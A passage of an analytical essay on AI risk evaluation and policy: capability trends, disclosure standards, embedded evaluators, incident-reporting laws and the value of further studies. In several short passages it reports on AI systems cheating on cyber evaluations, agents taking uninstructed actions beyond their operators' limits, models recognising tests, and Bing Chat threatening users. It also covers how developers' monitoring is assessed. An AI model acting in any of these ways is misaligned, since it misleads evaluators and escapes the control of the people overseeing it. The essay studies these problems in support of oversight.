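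METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each further 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had budgets of up to $10,000 each, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This kind of test should stay useful for longer because better models can keep scoring higher, at least until nobody can make the training any faster. However, the test covers only one task, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

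### What a six-month delay does to a result

METR's measurements since late 2024 show the length of tasks that models can handle doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if researchers collect their data in January and publish in July, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between the two dates.

We cannot conclude that the uplift has also grown 2.8-fold, partly because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

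Success rates also respond unevenly to growth in a model's time horizon. On a simple illustrative curve, a model with a 50 percent horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). In this example, *h* grows from 4 hours to 11.3.

| What the user needs from the model | Success in January | Success in July | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-hour task | 80% | 92% | 1.1 |
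| One 8-hour task | 33% | 59% | 1.8 |
| One 40-hour task | 9% | 22% | 2.4 |
| Five 8-hour tasks, all of them | 0.4% | 6.9% | 17 |

The same change in the model barely affects the chance of success for someone who needs one short task done, but greatly affects it for someone who needs five long ones. The last row assumes that the five tasks are independent, which is too simple. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third, so the chance of success depends a good deal on which tasks the attack requires.

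These are also success rates for the model, not for a person. If only one novice in ten could ever do the manual work, better advice from the model could not by itself raise the novices' success rate above 10 percent. Uplift can therefore grow by much less or much more than 2.8-fold in six months, and we cannot tell which from the trend in task length.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

Filters and access limits restrict the use of a closed model's dangerous abilities only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The time between the two releases is the open-weight lag.

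The lag before a comparable open-weight model arrives limits how long a finding is useful for preparing defences. If the lag is nine months, and testing and publication take six, a government that waits for the published result has three months left to tighten the screening of materials or repair vulnerable software. If the lag is four months, the open-weight model arrives two months before the result.

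Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave access to only about 50 companies. Logan Graham, who leads some of Anthropic's security testing, said that within a year the model would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer ones. The Decoder adds that other developers could release models of similar ability openly or without safeguards. Graham's forecast suggests that even Anthropic expected its restrictions to be useful for only a limited time.

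Researchers usually estimate the lag between closed and open-weight models by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when the best closed model first reached that score. If closed models gain 14 points a year and the best open-weight model is 7 points behind, the lag is six months. If closed models improved twice as fast and the gap stayed at 7 points, the lag would be three months.

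A general index can easily mislead about a particular danger, though. An open-weight model trained on data with most hazardous biology removed might be years behind in biology but almost level in programming. For a biology threshold, the relevant lag is the one measured on biology tests, with the open-weight model in the best set-up an attacker could build.

### Findings that may last longer

Some obstacles do not shrink every four months. A finding that most novices fail at the manual steps may outlast many findings about what models know, because a new model does not make cells grow faster or a novice's hands steadier. Computer systems present similar obstacles. XBOW found that access to a running system often matters more than the ability to read its code, and AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against defended company networks.

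People also take time to change how they work, as Bengio and colleagues note. Benchmark performance can improve long before people put it to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents finished its researchers' real tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. The October share ranged from 25 percent for writing some kinds of software to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

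In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate real ability. He calculates that agents complete real tasks 80 percent of the time only if the tasks take no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that at OpenAI this task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

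Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures himself, and part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while someone who already knows the project may do the same work up to ten times faster. The remaining three- or fourfold gap is still large. However, the argument is more convincing about the level of real-world ability than about how long findings last. OpenAI's success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so a developer that relied in October on the figure from March would have underestimated the rate by half.

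Slow adoption offers less protection against attacks than against job losses, because employment depends on what most firms do, while an attack requires only one person who adopts the new tool early. Physical obstacles are a better reason to trust an older finding, but they can also disappear suddenly. If a future model could watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, a result that had held for three years might no longer hold a month later. A developer could name such a change in advance as a reason to repeat the trial.

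### Margins and forecast dates

A developer can allow for test results going out of date by acting before a model reaches the threshold. If ability doubles every *d* months and the next test is *m* months away, the developer has to act once the model's ability is within a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) of the threshold.

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
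| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. A company that tests once a year would have to add safeguards when its models reach 5 hours. If it tested every three months, it could wait until they reached about 24 hours. Frequent testing is therefore much less of a burden than a wide margin if safeguards are burdensome.

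The table assumes a trend across successive models, so it suits a company that keeps releasing new ones. It is a poor guide to how much one fixed model could gain from better tools. That gain might be nothing, or it might be 14-fold, as with Project Naptime. Margins also need a test that isn't saturated and a scale on which "half as capable" means something. Task length provides such a scale for hacking and programming, but nobody has a comparable one for help with a biological weapon.

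Developers could instead forecast when their models will cross a threshold and schedule the expensive work accordingly, but the accuracy of these forecasts depends on the trend they use. If a threshold in November 2025 was 16 times the best model's time horizon, or four doublings away, models would cross it in July 2028 at AISI's estimate of 8 months per doubling. At the revised 4.7 months, they would cross it in about June 2027, and results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 pointed to an even earlier date. Trends can also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months but also describes a scenario in which growth returns to 7-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

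A single forecast date is therefore of little use, but a range can still guide decisions. The developer should have its safeguards ready by the earliest date in the range.

### Standing panels and calibrated tests

Recruitment, screening and ethics approval take up much of the time between planning a human trial and publishing it. A standing panel of participants would let researchers begin soon after a model is released. If a panel cut a trial from ten months to six, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, that length would grow 2.8-fold before the results were published, instead of 5.7-fold.

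The panel itself would go out of date, however, because people who have practised a laboratory task once are no longer novices at it. The organisers would have to replace members regularly or give each person new tasks. Working habits also change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. A panel would shorten the delay, but each trial would still need hundreds of people and several weeks of work.

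Written tests are fast enough to keep up with model releases. Researchers could calibrate them against human trials by giving the same written test to every model used in a trial. Suppose a model that scored 40 percent on the test gave novices 2 percentage points of uplift, and one that scored 60 percent gave 5 points. If a new model scored 70 percent, the developer could extend a straight line through those two results and have an estimate of 6.5 points within days.

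Two trials of ordinary size cannot support such a line. If each uplift figure has a 95 percent margin of plus or minus 4 points, the difference between them is 3 points plus or minus 5.7, so the data don't even establish that higher scores go with more uplift. The researchers would need larger trials or more of them, preferably of models with widely different scores. They would also need a test on which models don't already score near the maximum, because a written test on which every new model scores 93 percent would give the same prediction for all of them.

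Calibration can also go out of date. Naam finds that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing, which would mean that a conversion worked out last year now overstates what models do in practice. The conversion could equally understate the danger if a new model helps with something the written test leaves out, such as judging a photograph of a failed experiment. The estimate is most reliable for a model that scores between two models already tested in trials and helps people in much the same way. It is weakest when a model scores above every calibrated one, which is also when a developer needs it most, so that is when another trial is most worth paying for.

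## Scarce evidence and decisions made without it

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about a model before anyone finishes the trials that would inform their decisions, and some of those trials will never take place. The remedy depends on why the evidence is missing. For example, a law requiring disclosure cannot produce results from a trial that nobody has run.

### Missing, withheld and uncheckable evidence

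Some evidence does not exist because the event it would describe has not happened. There is no known case of a novice starting an epidemic with an AI model's help, so nobody can estimate the rate from past cases. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. If every flight carried the same risk, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

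The law can also prevent researchers from producing evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons just by studying how AI can help with weapons development.

Other evidence exists, but the people who hold it do not share it. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that had caused them. A company may withhold details of a model's training to protect its investment, or a test question about a pathogen to protect the public, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. Governments also classify much of what they know about how other states use AI.

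Developers also publish results that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gives the model's score on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that Anthropic's report includes no sample question. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which have very different implications for risk.

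### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what a developer should disclose when it reports a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks but not uplift trials.

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
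|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question; the score that would rule a capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; how far human graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were on; the prompts and tools |
| Performance | The number of runs; the uncertainty in the score |
| Baseline | How human experts scored, and how the developer recruited them |
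| Interpretation | What would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to study the results before release |

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. A full description still lets others see that the test is poor.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled the differences. They then invited each company to object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and 8 of those were met fully. Each company did much worse than this combined result, even on its best-reported test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind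 5 of 19.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. They had not yet published their recommendation to use the harder format when OpenAI released its report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

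Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

The three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has since become more detailed. They also chose companies that already disclosed a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to score.

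### Companies that assess themselves

A developer chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, what to publish and whether the results permit a release. It also makes money from the release, so it has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while other people bear much of the harm if the model proves dangerous. It also finds no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

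Selective reporting can distort the evidence even when every published figure is real. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous-capability test varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. A company that runs the test ten times and publishes only the lowest score will understate the model's average by about 8 points. Reporting the number of runs and a representative score, as STREAM recommends, would expose this.

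McCaslin and colleagues cite worse conduct in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data for five years on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. These cases are a good reason for outside checks, but they don't show that AI developers have done the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted models without proof that the models were dangerous, which a company interested only in quick sales would not have done.

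### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

Outside checks would make test results more credible, but the results might still be a poor guide to what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". In one study it describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

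The same report calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Models improve from month to month, while evidence about their harms arrives slowly and major laws usually take years to pass. A government that acts early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Policy recommendations are outside the report's scope, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

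### The argument for waiting

Several politicians, investors and academics have called for "evidence-based AI policy". Casper and colleagues, who are critics of the idea, quote many of them and caution that they don't all agree with one another. Put together, their statements suggest this argument:

1. Costly rules do certain harm now, and badly designed ones may also fail to prevent the danger.
2. Nobody has shown that advanced AI adds a serious risk beyond that of existing technology.
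3. Forecasts cannot replace the missing evidence, because there are no past cases to calibrate them.
4. If the danger is real, clear evidence will appear in time to act on it.
5. Costly rules should therefore wait for that evidence.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, defends the second premise by arguing that new regulation should wait until people understand AI's marginal risk. The third comes from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI "not meaningful".

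The first premise is true of a ban on training large models, but a duty to report accidents is far less burdensome. The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because the existing studies could easily have missed a real effect. For instance, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would usually have missed a doubling of novices' success rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody knows how well calibrated forecasts of catastrophe are. But a government that waits is also relying on a forecast, that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, and the statements that Casper and colleagues quote don't support it.

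### The argument against waiting

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Some possible harms are enormous and hard to reverse.
2. The first clear evidence of such a harm may be the harm itself.
3. Protections take months or years to prepare.
4. The danger is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing for it.

If all four premises are true, some protections have to come before clear evidence. People often leave out the fourth, but without it the argument would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster.

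The second premise is more plausible for AI agents than for biological weapons, so waiting for incidents is more defensible for agents. With agents, the break-ins of 2026 gave warning before any catastrophe and led developers to strengthen their monitoring. A biological attack might give no such warning, because the first one to succeed could start an epidemic. Failed plots would also be a warning, but the police may keep them secret.

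Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and AI companies fund or employ many of these researchers. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent call for high standards of evidence, did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. The omission was a serious lapse, but it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

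They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics for delaying regulation. The comparison fits evidence that companies have but don't release. It fits much less well for evidence about how many people would try to start an epidemic, because no AI company has that evidence.

### Where the burden of proof should lie

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 percent a year. If we know only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 1 percent, adopting the safeguard could waste up to $1.5 billion a year in expectation, and going without it could cost up to $3 billion.

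With numbers like these, it could be reasonable to wait a year for a trial that will narrow the range. But if nobody is running such a trial, the government will face the same choice next year with the same evidence, and will have accepted a year of risk for no benefit. Advocates of waiting should therefore be able to say what evidence they are waiting for and who is collecting it.

Casper and colleagues similarly argue that regulation should aim first to help people identify and study the risks, and they propose 15 goals for doing so. Their opponents may not object to much of this. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and also calls for a registry and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes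 faster than detailed rules can.

A reporting duty can be justified with little evidence of harm because it imposes little burden, a government can repeal it, and it produces the evidence that both sides want.

When the decision is whether to release a particular model, however, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has the model, the data and the staff to test it, while its critics usually have none of these. But a safe model must be able to meet the standard. No developer can prove that a model carries no risk, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A demanding but achievable rule would require the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the uplift is below a stated limit.

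Those who propose a lasting restriction on all developers, such as a ten-year ban on a kind of research, should bear much more of the burden of proof. Such a ban would also prevent some of the research that could show whether it was necessary.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a model by sending it prompts over the internet. This shows how the model responds but reveals little about how the developer uses and supervises it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as employees would, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

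The first such assessment of an AI developer was METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, which exposed weaknesses the company had not known about. This kind of work produces new evidence as well as revealing evidence that a company is withholding.

The second assessment shows how the terms of access can limit an investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, which were often unreliable.

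The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let a company redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it. Anthropic's right to redact METR's November report was much broader. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

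Evaluators embedded in a company may learn its trade secrets, and they take up employees' time. The company can reduce the risk to its secrets by limiting what evaluators take out of the building and where they may work next. Evaluators' independence is harder to protect, because a company that dislikes a finding can refuse to invite them back. A legal right of access would protect their independence better than a chief executive's promise.

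### Incident reports and monitoring

Incident reports can show how often things go wrong outside tests, but only if readers know how much the company uses its models. Ten incidents in 10 million agent runs is one in a million, while ten in 10,000 is one in a thousand. A company with good monitoring will also find and report more incidents than a careless one, so it may look more dangerous. Regulators should therefore ask for the number of runs and the share that the company monitored.

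Developers can also monitor how customers use a model. This could provide better evidence of how many people seek help with an attack, which is one of the weakest inputs to estimates of biological risk. But such people are very rare. Suppose 50 out of 100 million users want help with a biological attack, and a filter flags 90 percent of them but also 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 45 would-be attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so the raw count of flags would be almost useless as a measure of the threat.

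Human reviewers can clear most innocent users, but some attackers will avoid the filter by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Others will use open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer can see them. The number of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum. Developers could share that number with governments without handing over customers' conversations.

### Sharing dangerous results

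Some details of a biological test could help an attacker, so developers should not have to publish everything. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the developer's public report. When Reed and colleagues scored model reports, they were prepared to accept such a statement in place of the details.

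The statement is useful only if it is specific. Readers learn very little from "Experts reviewed our methods." They would learn much more if an institute stated that it had read all the questions, repeated some of the runs and found the elicitation as good as its own. Developers can often also publish a sample question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

Governments could help by telling researchers in advance which studies weapons treaties and security laws allow. Otherwise, careful researchers may avoid a lawful study because they can't be sure it is lawful.

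### What the law will make available

Three American states now require large AI developers to disclose some of this evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes their shared core requirements as a safety framework, public transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents to the state.

| Law | When it applies | Main differences |
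|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries to the state of the risks from internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audits |

New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), companies have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts that make it reasonable to think so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

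The public may not learn much from these reports, because, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, the state's public-records law does not cover them. The definition of an incident is also narrow in places. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, would have to qualify under another part of the definition. The quarterly summaries may be more useful to officials, because they cover models that a company uses internally but has not released.

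New York may also produce some evidence itself. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, including how to assess risks and report serious incidents. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. By December 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta.

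Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the annual audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit requirement begins only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. They can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if a threshold is vaguely worded, they will have little to check the results against.

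## Which studies would reduce the uncertainty most

Funders and developers can't run every study that might help, so they have to choose. The studies that would teach them most about AI may not be the ones that would improve decisions most. Decision theorists define the "value of information" as how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a study's result than without it. If a developer would do the same thing whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision.

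### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model gives novices dangerous uplift. Safeguards would cost $10 million, and omitting them when they are needed would cost $100 million.

Without further evidence, omitting the safeguards has an expected cost of 20 (0.2 × 100), so the developer adds them at a cost of 10. If it knew for certain whether the uplift was real, it would add them only in the 20 percent of cases that need them, and the expected cost would fall to 2 (0.2 × 10). Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 8 (10 − 2), which is the most any study could be worth.

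A real trial sometimes misses uplift and sometimes shows uplift that isn't there. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5 percent and the developer adds safeguards only if the trial shows uplift.

| Step | Trial detects real uplift 60% of the time | Trial detects it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial reports uplift | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 |
| Expected cost of safeguards | 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 | 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 |
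| Chance that uplift is real and the trial misses it | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Expected cost of those misses | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Total expected cost | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Value of the trial | 10 − 9.6 = 0.4 | 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 |

The first trial is worth so little because a negative result lowers the chance of dangerous uplift only from 20 to 9.5 percent (0.08/0.84), just under the 10 percent at which safeguards become worthwhile. A negative result from the second trial lowers it from 20 to 2.6 percent.

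A trial with less than about a 58 percent chance of detecting real uplift has no value here, because the developer would keep its safeguards even after a negative result. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With that chance of detection, a negative result would lower the estimated chance of danger only from 20 to 14 percent.

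A small trial can still be useful to a developer that starts out less worried. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 5 percent, it will omit the safeguards unless it sees new evidence of danger. A positive result from a trial with 36 percent power would raise its estimate to about 27 percent, and it would then add the safeguards, which makes the trial worth about 1.1. Small trials can therefore justify adding safeguards but seldom justify removing them.

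Making a trial larger can increase its value much faster than its cost. If a model doubles novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial that tests only for an increase needs about 200 people per group for a 60 percent chance of detecting the effect, and 475 for a 90 percent chance. The larger trial has 2.4 times as many people but is worth over 14 times as much.

Accepting more false alarms takes even fewer resources, because it requires no extra participants. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the trial with 200 people per group would detect the doubling about 86 percent of the time, and its value would rise from 0.4 to 3.8. Scientists usually limit false alarms to 5 percent to keep mistaken findings out of the literature, but that limit suits this decision badly because a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless safeguard.

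The value of a study also depends on how evenly balanced the developer's options are. Perfect knowledge is worth the most when the chance of danger is 10 percent, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. It is worth 9 at that point, but 0.9 when the chance is 1 percent. At 50 percent, even the trial that detects uplift 90 percent of the time is worth only 0.25, because a negative result would still leave a 9.5 percent chance of danger, just below the break-even point.

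### Studies that overlap or arrive late

Two studies together can be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it gives large uplift (a 40 percent chance) and enough people would use it for an attack (a 50 percent chance). If the two are independent, the chance of danger is again 20 percent. Knowing the uplift for certain would be worth 6 and knowing the number of attackers would be worth 5, but knowing both would be worth only 8. The second study would therefore add 3 if it measured uplift, or 2 if it measured the number of attackers.

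This is a reason to do the cheaper study first. In this example, there is a 50% chance that the study of attackers would find too few to matter, and the developer could then skip the uplift trial. In reality, no study would determine the number of attackers with certainty, so the saving would be smaller.

A study can inform a decision only if its results arrive before the decision is made. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Six weeks is long enough for many computer tests, but too short for a laboratory trial with eight weeks of sessions, which also needs time for recruitment and analysis.

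A late result can still inform decisions about the next model, or about whether to keep safeguards on the current one. If the costs in the example build up evenly over a year and the trial reports after six months, it can improve decisions only for the second half of the year, and the trial's value falls from 5.8 to 2.9. Open-weight models shorten the useful period further. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

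### Comparing the candidates

The costs below are rough estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The uplift trial's 950 participants would spend a total of about 148,000 hours in the laboratory if each spent as long there as Hong's participants did. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to $3.7 million. The durations are also estimates, except where the table marks them as published.

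| Study | Premise it tests | Cost | Duration | Result that would change a decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large uplift trial | 3: the capability gives people uplift | $5–15 million | 8 weeks of sessions (published); about a year in all | The highest plausible uplift is below a tolerable limit | Newer models appear before it reports |
| Validation of cheap tests | 2: the tests measure the capability | Under $1 million, on top of several trials | 1–2 years | Scores predict uplift well enough to replace some trials | Least reliable for the strongest models |
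| Data on attempts and bottlenecks | 4: the uplift makes the risk unacceptable | $1–5 million | 6–18 months | Attempts are ten times rarer or more common than assumed | Past attackers did not have this AI, and many records are secret |
| Elicitation study | 2: the tests measure the capability | $0.1–1 million per model | 2–10 weeks | Better tools carry a failing model past the threshold | Continued failure does not prove inability |
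| Propensity study | 5: the dangerous routes pass through the threshold | $0.1–2 million per model | 1–6 months | Unauthorised actions exceed a set rate in realistic work | The model may recognise the test |
| Incident data | 5, and partly 6: the finding still holds | $1–5 million a year | 6 days for one outside investigation (published); a year or more for trends | Incidents per million runs rise, or a safeguard fails | Depends on monitoring and honest reporting |

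For a release a few weeks away, elicitation should come first because it is among the cheapest items in the table, it can finish in time, and the later studies depend on it. A trial that gives novices a badly configured model will understate the uplift, however many people take part. Testers also need to check how the model got its answers, since AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies value-of-information reasoning within a single evaluation. It keeps running tests where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

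Propensity studies and incident data are more useful than studies of novices for assessing what agents do inside the company. Incident data initially yield more for the effort, because the agents are already running and the developer mainly has to monitor them and count incidents. Until recently, each company could decide what to count. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published shared definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

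"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker tricked the agent into doing with hidden instructions. This exclusion makes the count a cleaner measure of propensity, but a company that reported only control incidents would leave out much of the misuse.

Near misses are especially valuable because they are probably more common than incidents and do less harm. But the new US guidance does not require companies to share either with the agencies, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's term.) Britain may go further, as its AI minister has announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

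For biological weapons, collecting data on attempts and bottlenecks deserves priority over running another uplift trial of the size run so far. The attempt rate is the most uncertain of the main inputs to the risk estimates, and even a rough estimate of it could change them more than a precise measurement of uplift. Governments will have to do much of this work because police and intelligence agencies hold the best records. They could begin with exercises that test existing controls on materials, since these exercises do not require predicting what attackers want.

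If the decision is still close, a large uplift trial should follow, with several developers sharing its cost. Running a 150-person trial for each new model would be a poor use of the same money.

Whoever runs the large trial should also use it to validate cheap tests, because a validated test can inform decisions about many later models as well as those in the trial. If a calibrated written test were right as often as the 400-person trial with the 20 percent false-alarm rate, it would be worth 3.8 for each model, or 38 over ten releases that posed the same decision. The test may well be less accurate, particularly for models stronger than those in the trials, but it could be much less accurate and still repay its cost.

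Developers have too little reason to pay for these studies themselves. If a company would bear only 5 of the 100 units of harm in the example, it would do better to omit the safeguards even if it knew that the uplift was real, so no study would have any value to it. The good trial would be worth more to the public than before, because without it the company would leave the safeguards out. This is a strong argument for funding such studies publicly or legally requiring them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* helps by identifying the actors best placed to address each unresolved problem.

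### Choosing which biological tools to test

There are far too many specialised biological AI tools to test each one in depth, which is a good reason to do cheap studies before expensive ones. Each tool is built for a narrow task, such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will behave. Smith, Rose and colleagues explain in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* why methods for testing chatbots do not transfer easily to these tools. An assessor who tests whether a protein-design tool can design new toxins learns nothing about a tool that assembles genomes, and each tool requires different expertise to use well.

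It is hard even to list the riskiest biological tools, because many universities and firms develop leading ones, whereas the leading chatbots come from a few large companies. Training compute is also little help in identifying them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, over 3,000 times fewer than the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

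Smith and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore propose a form of triage:

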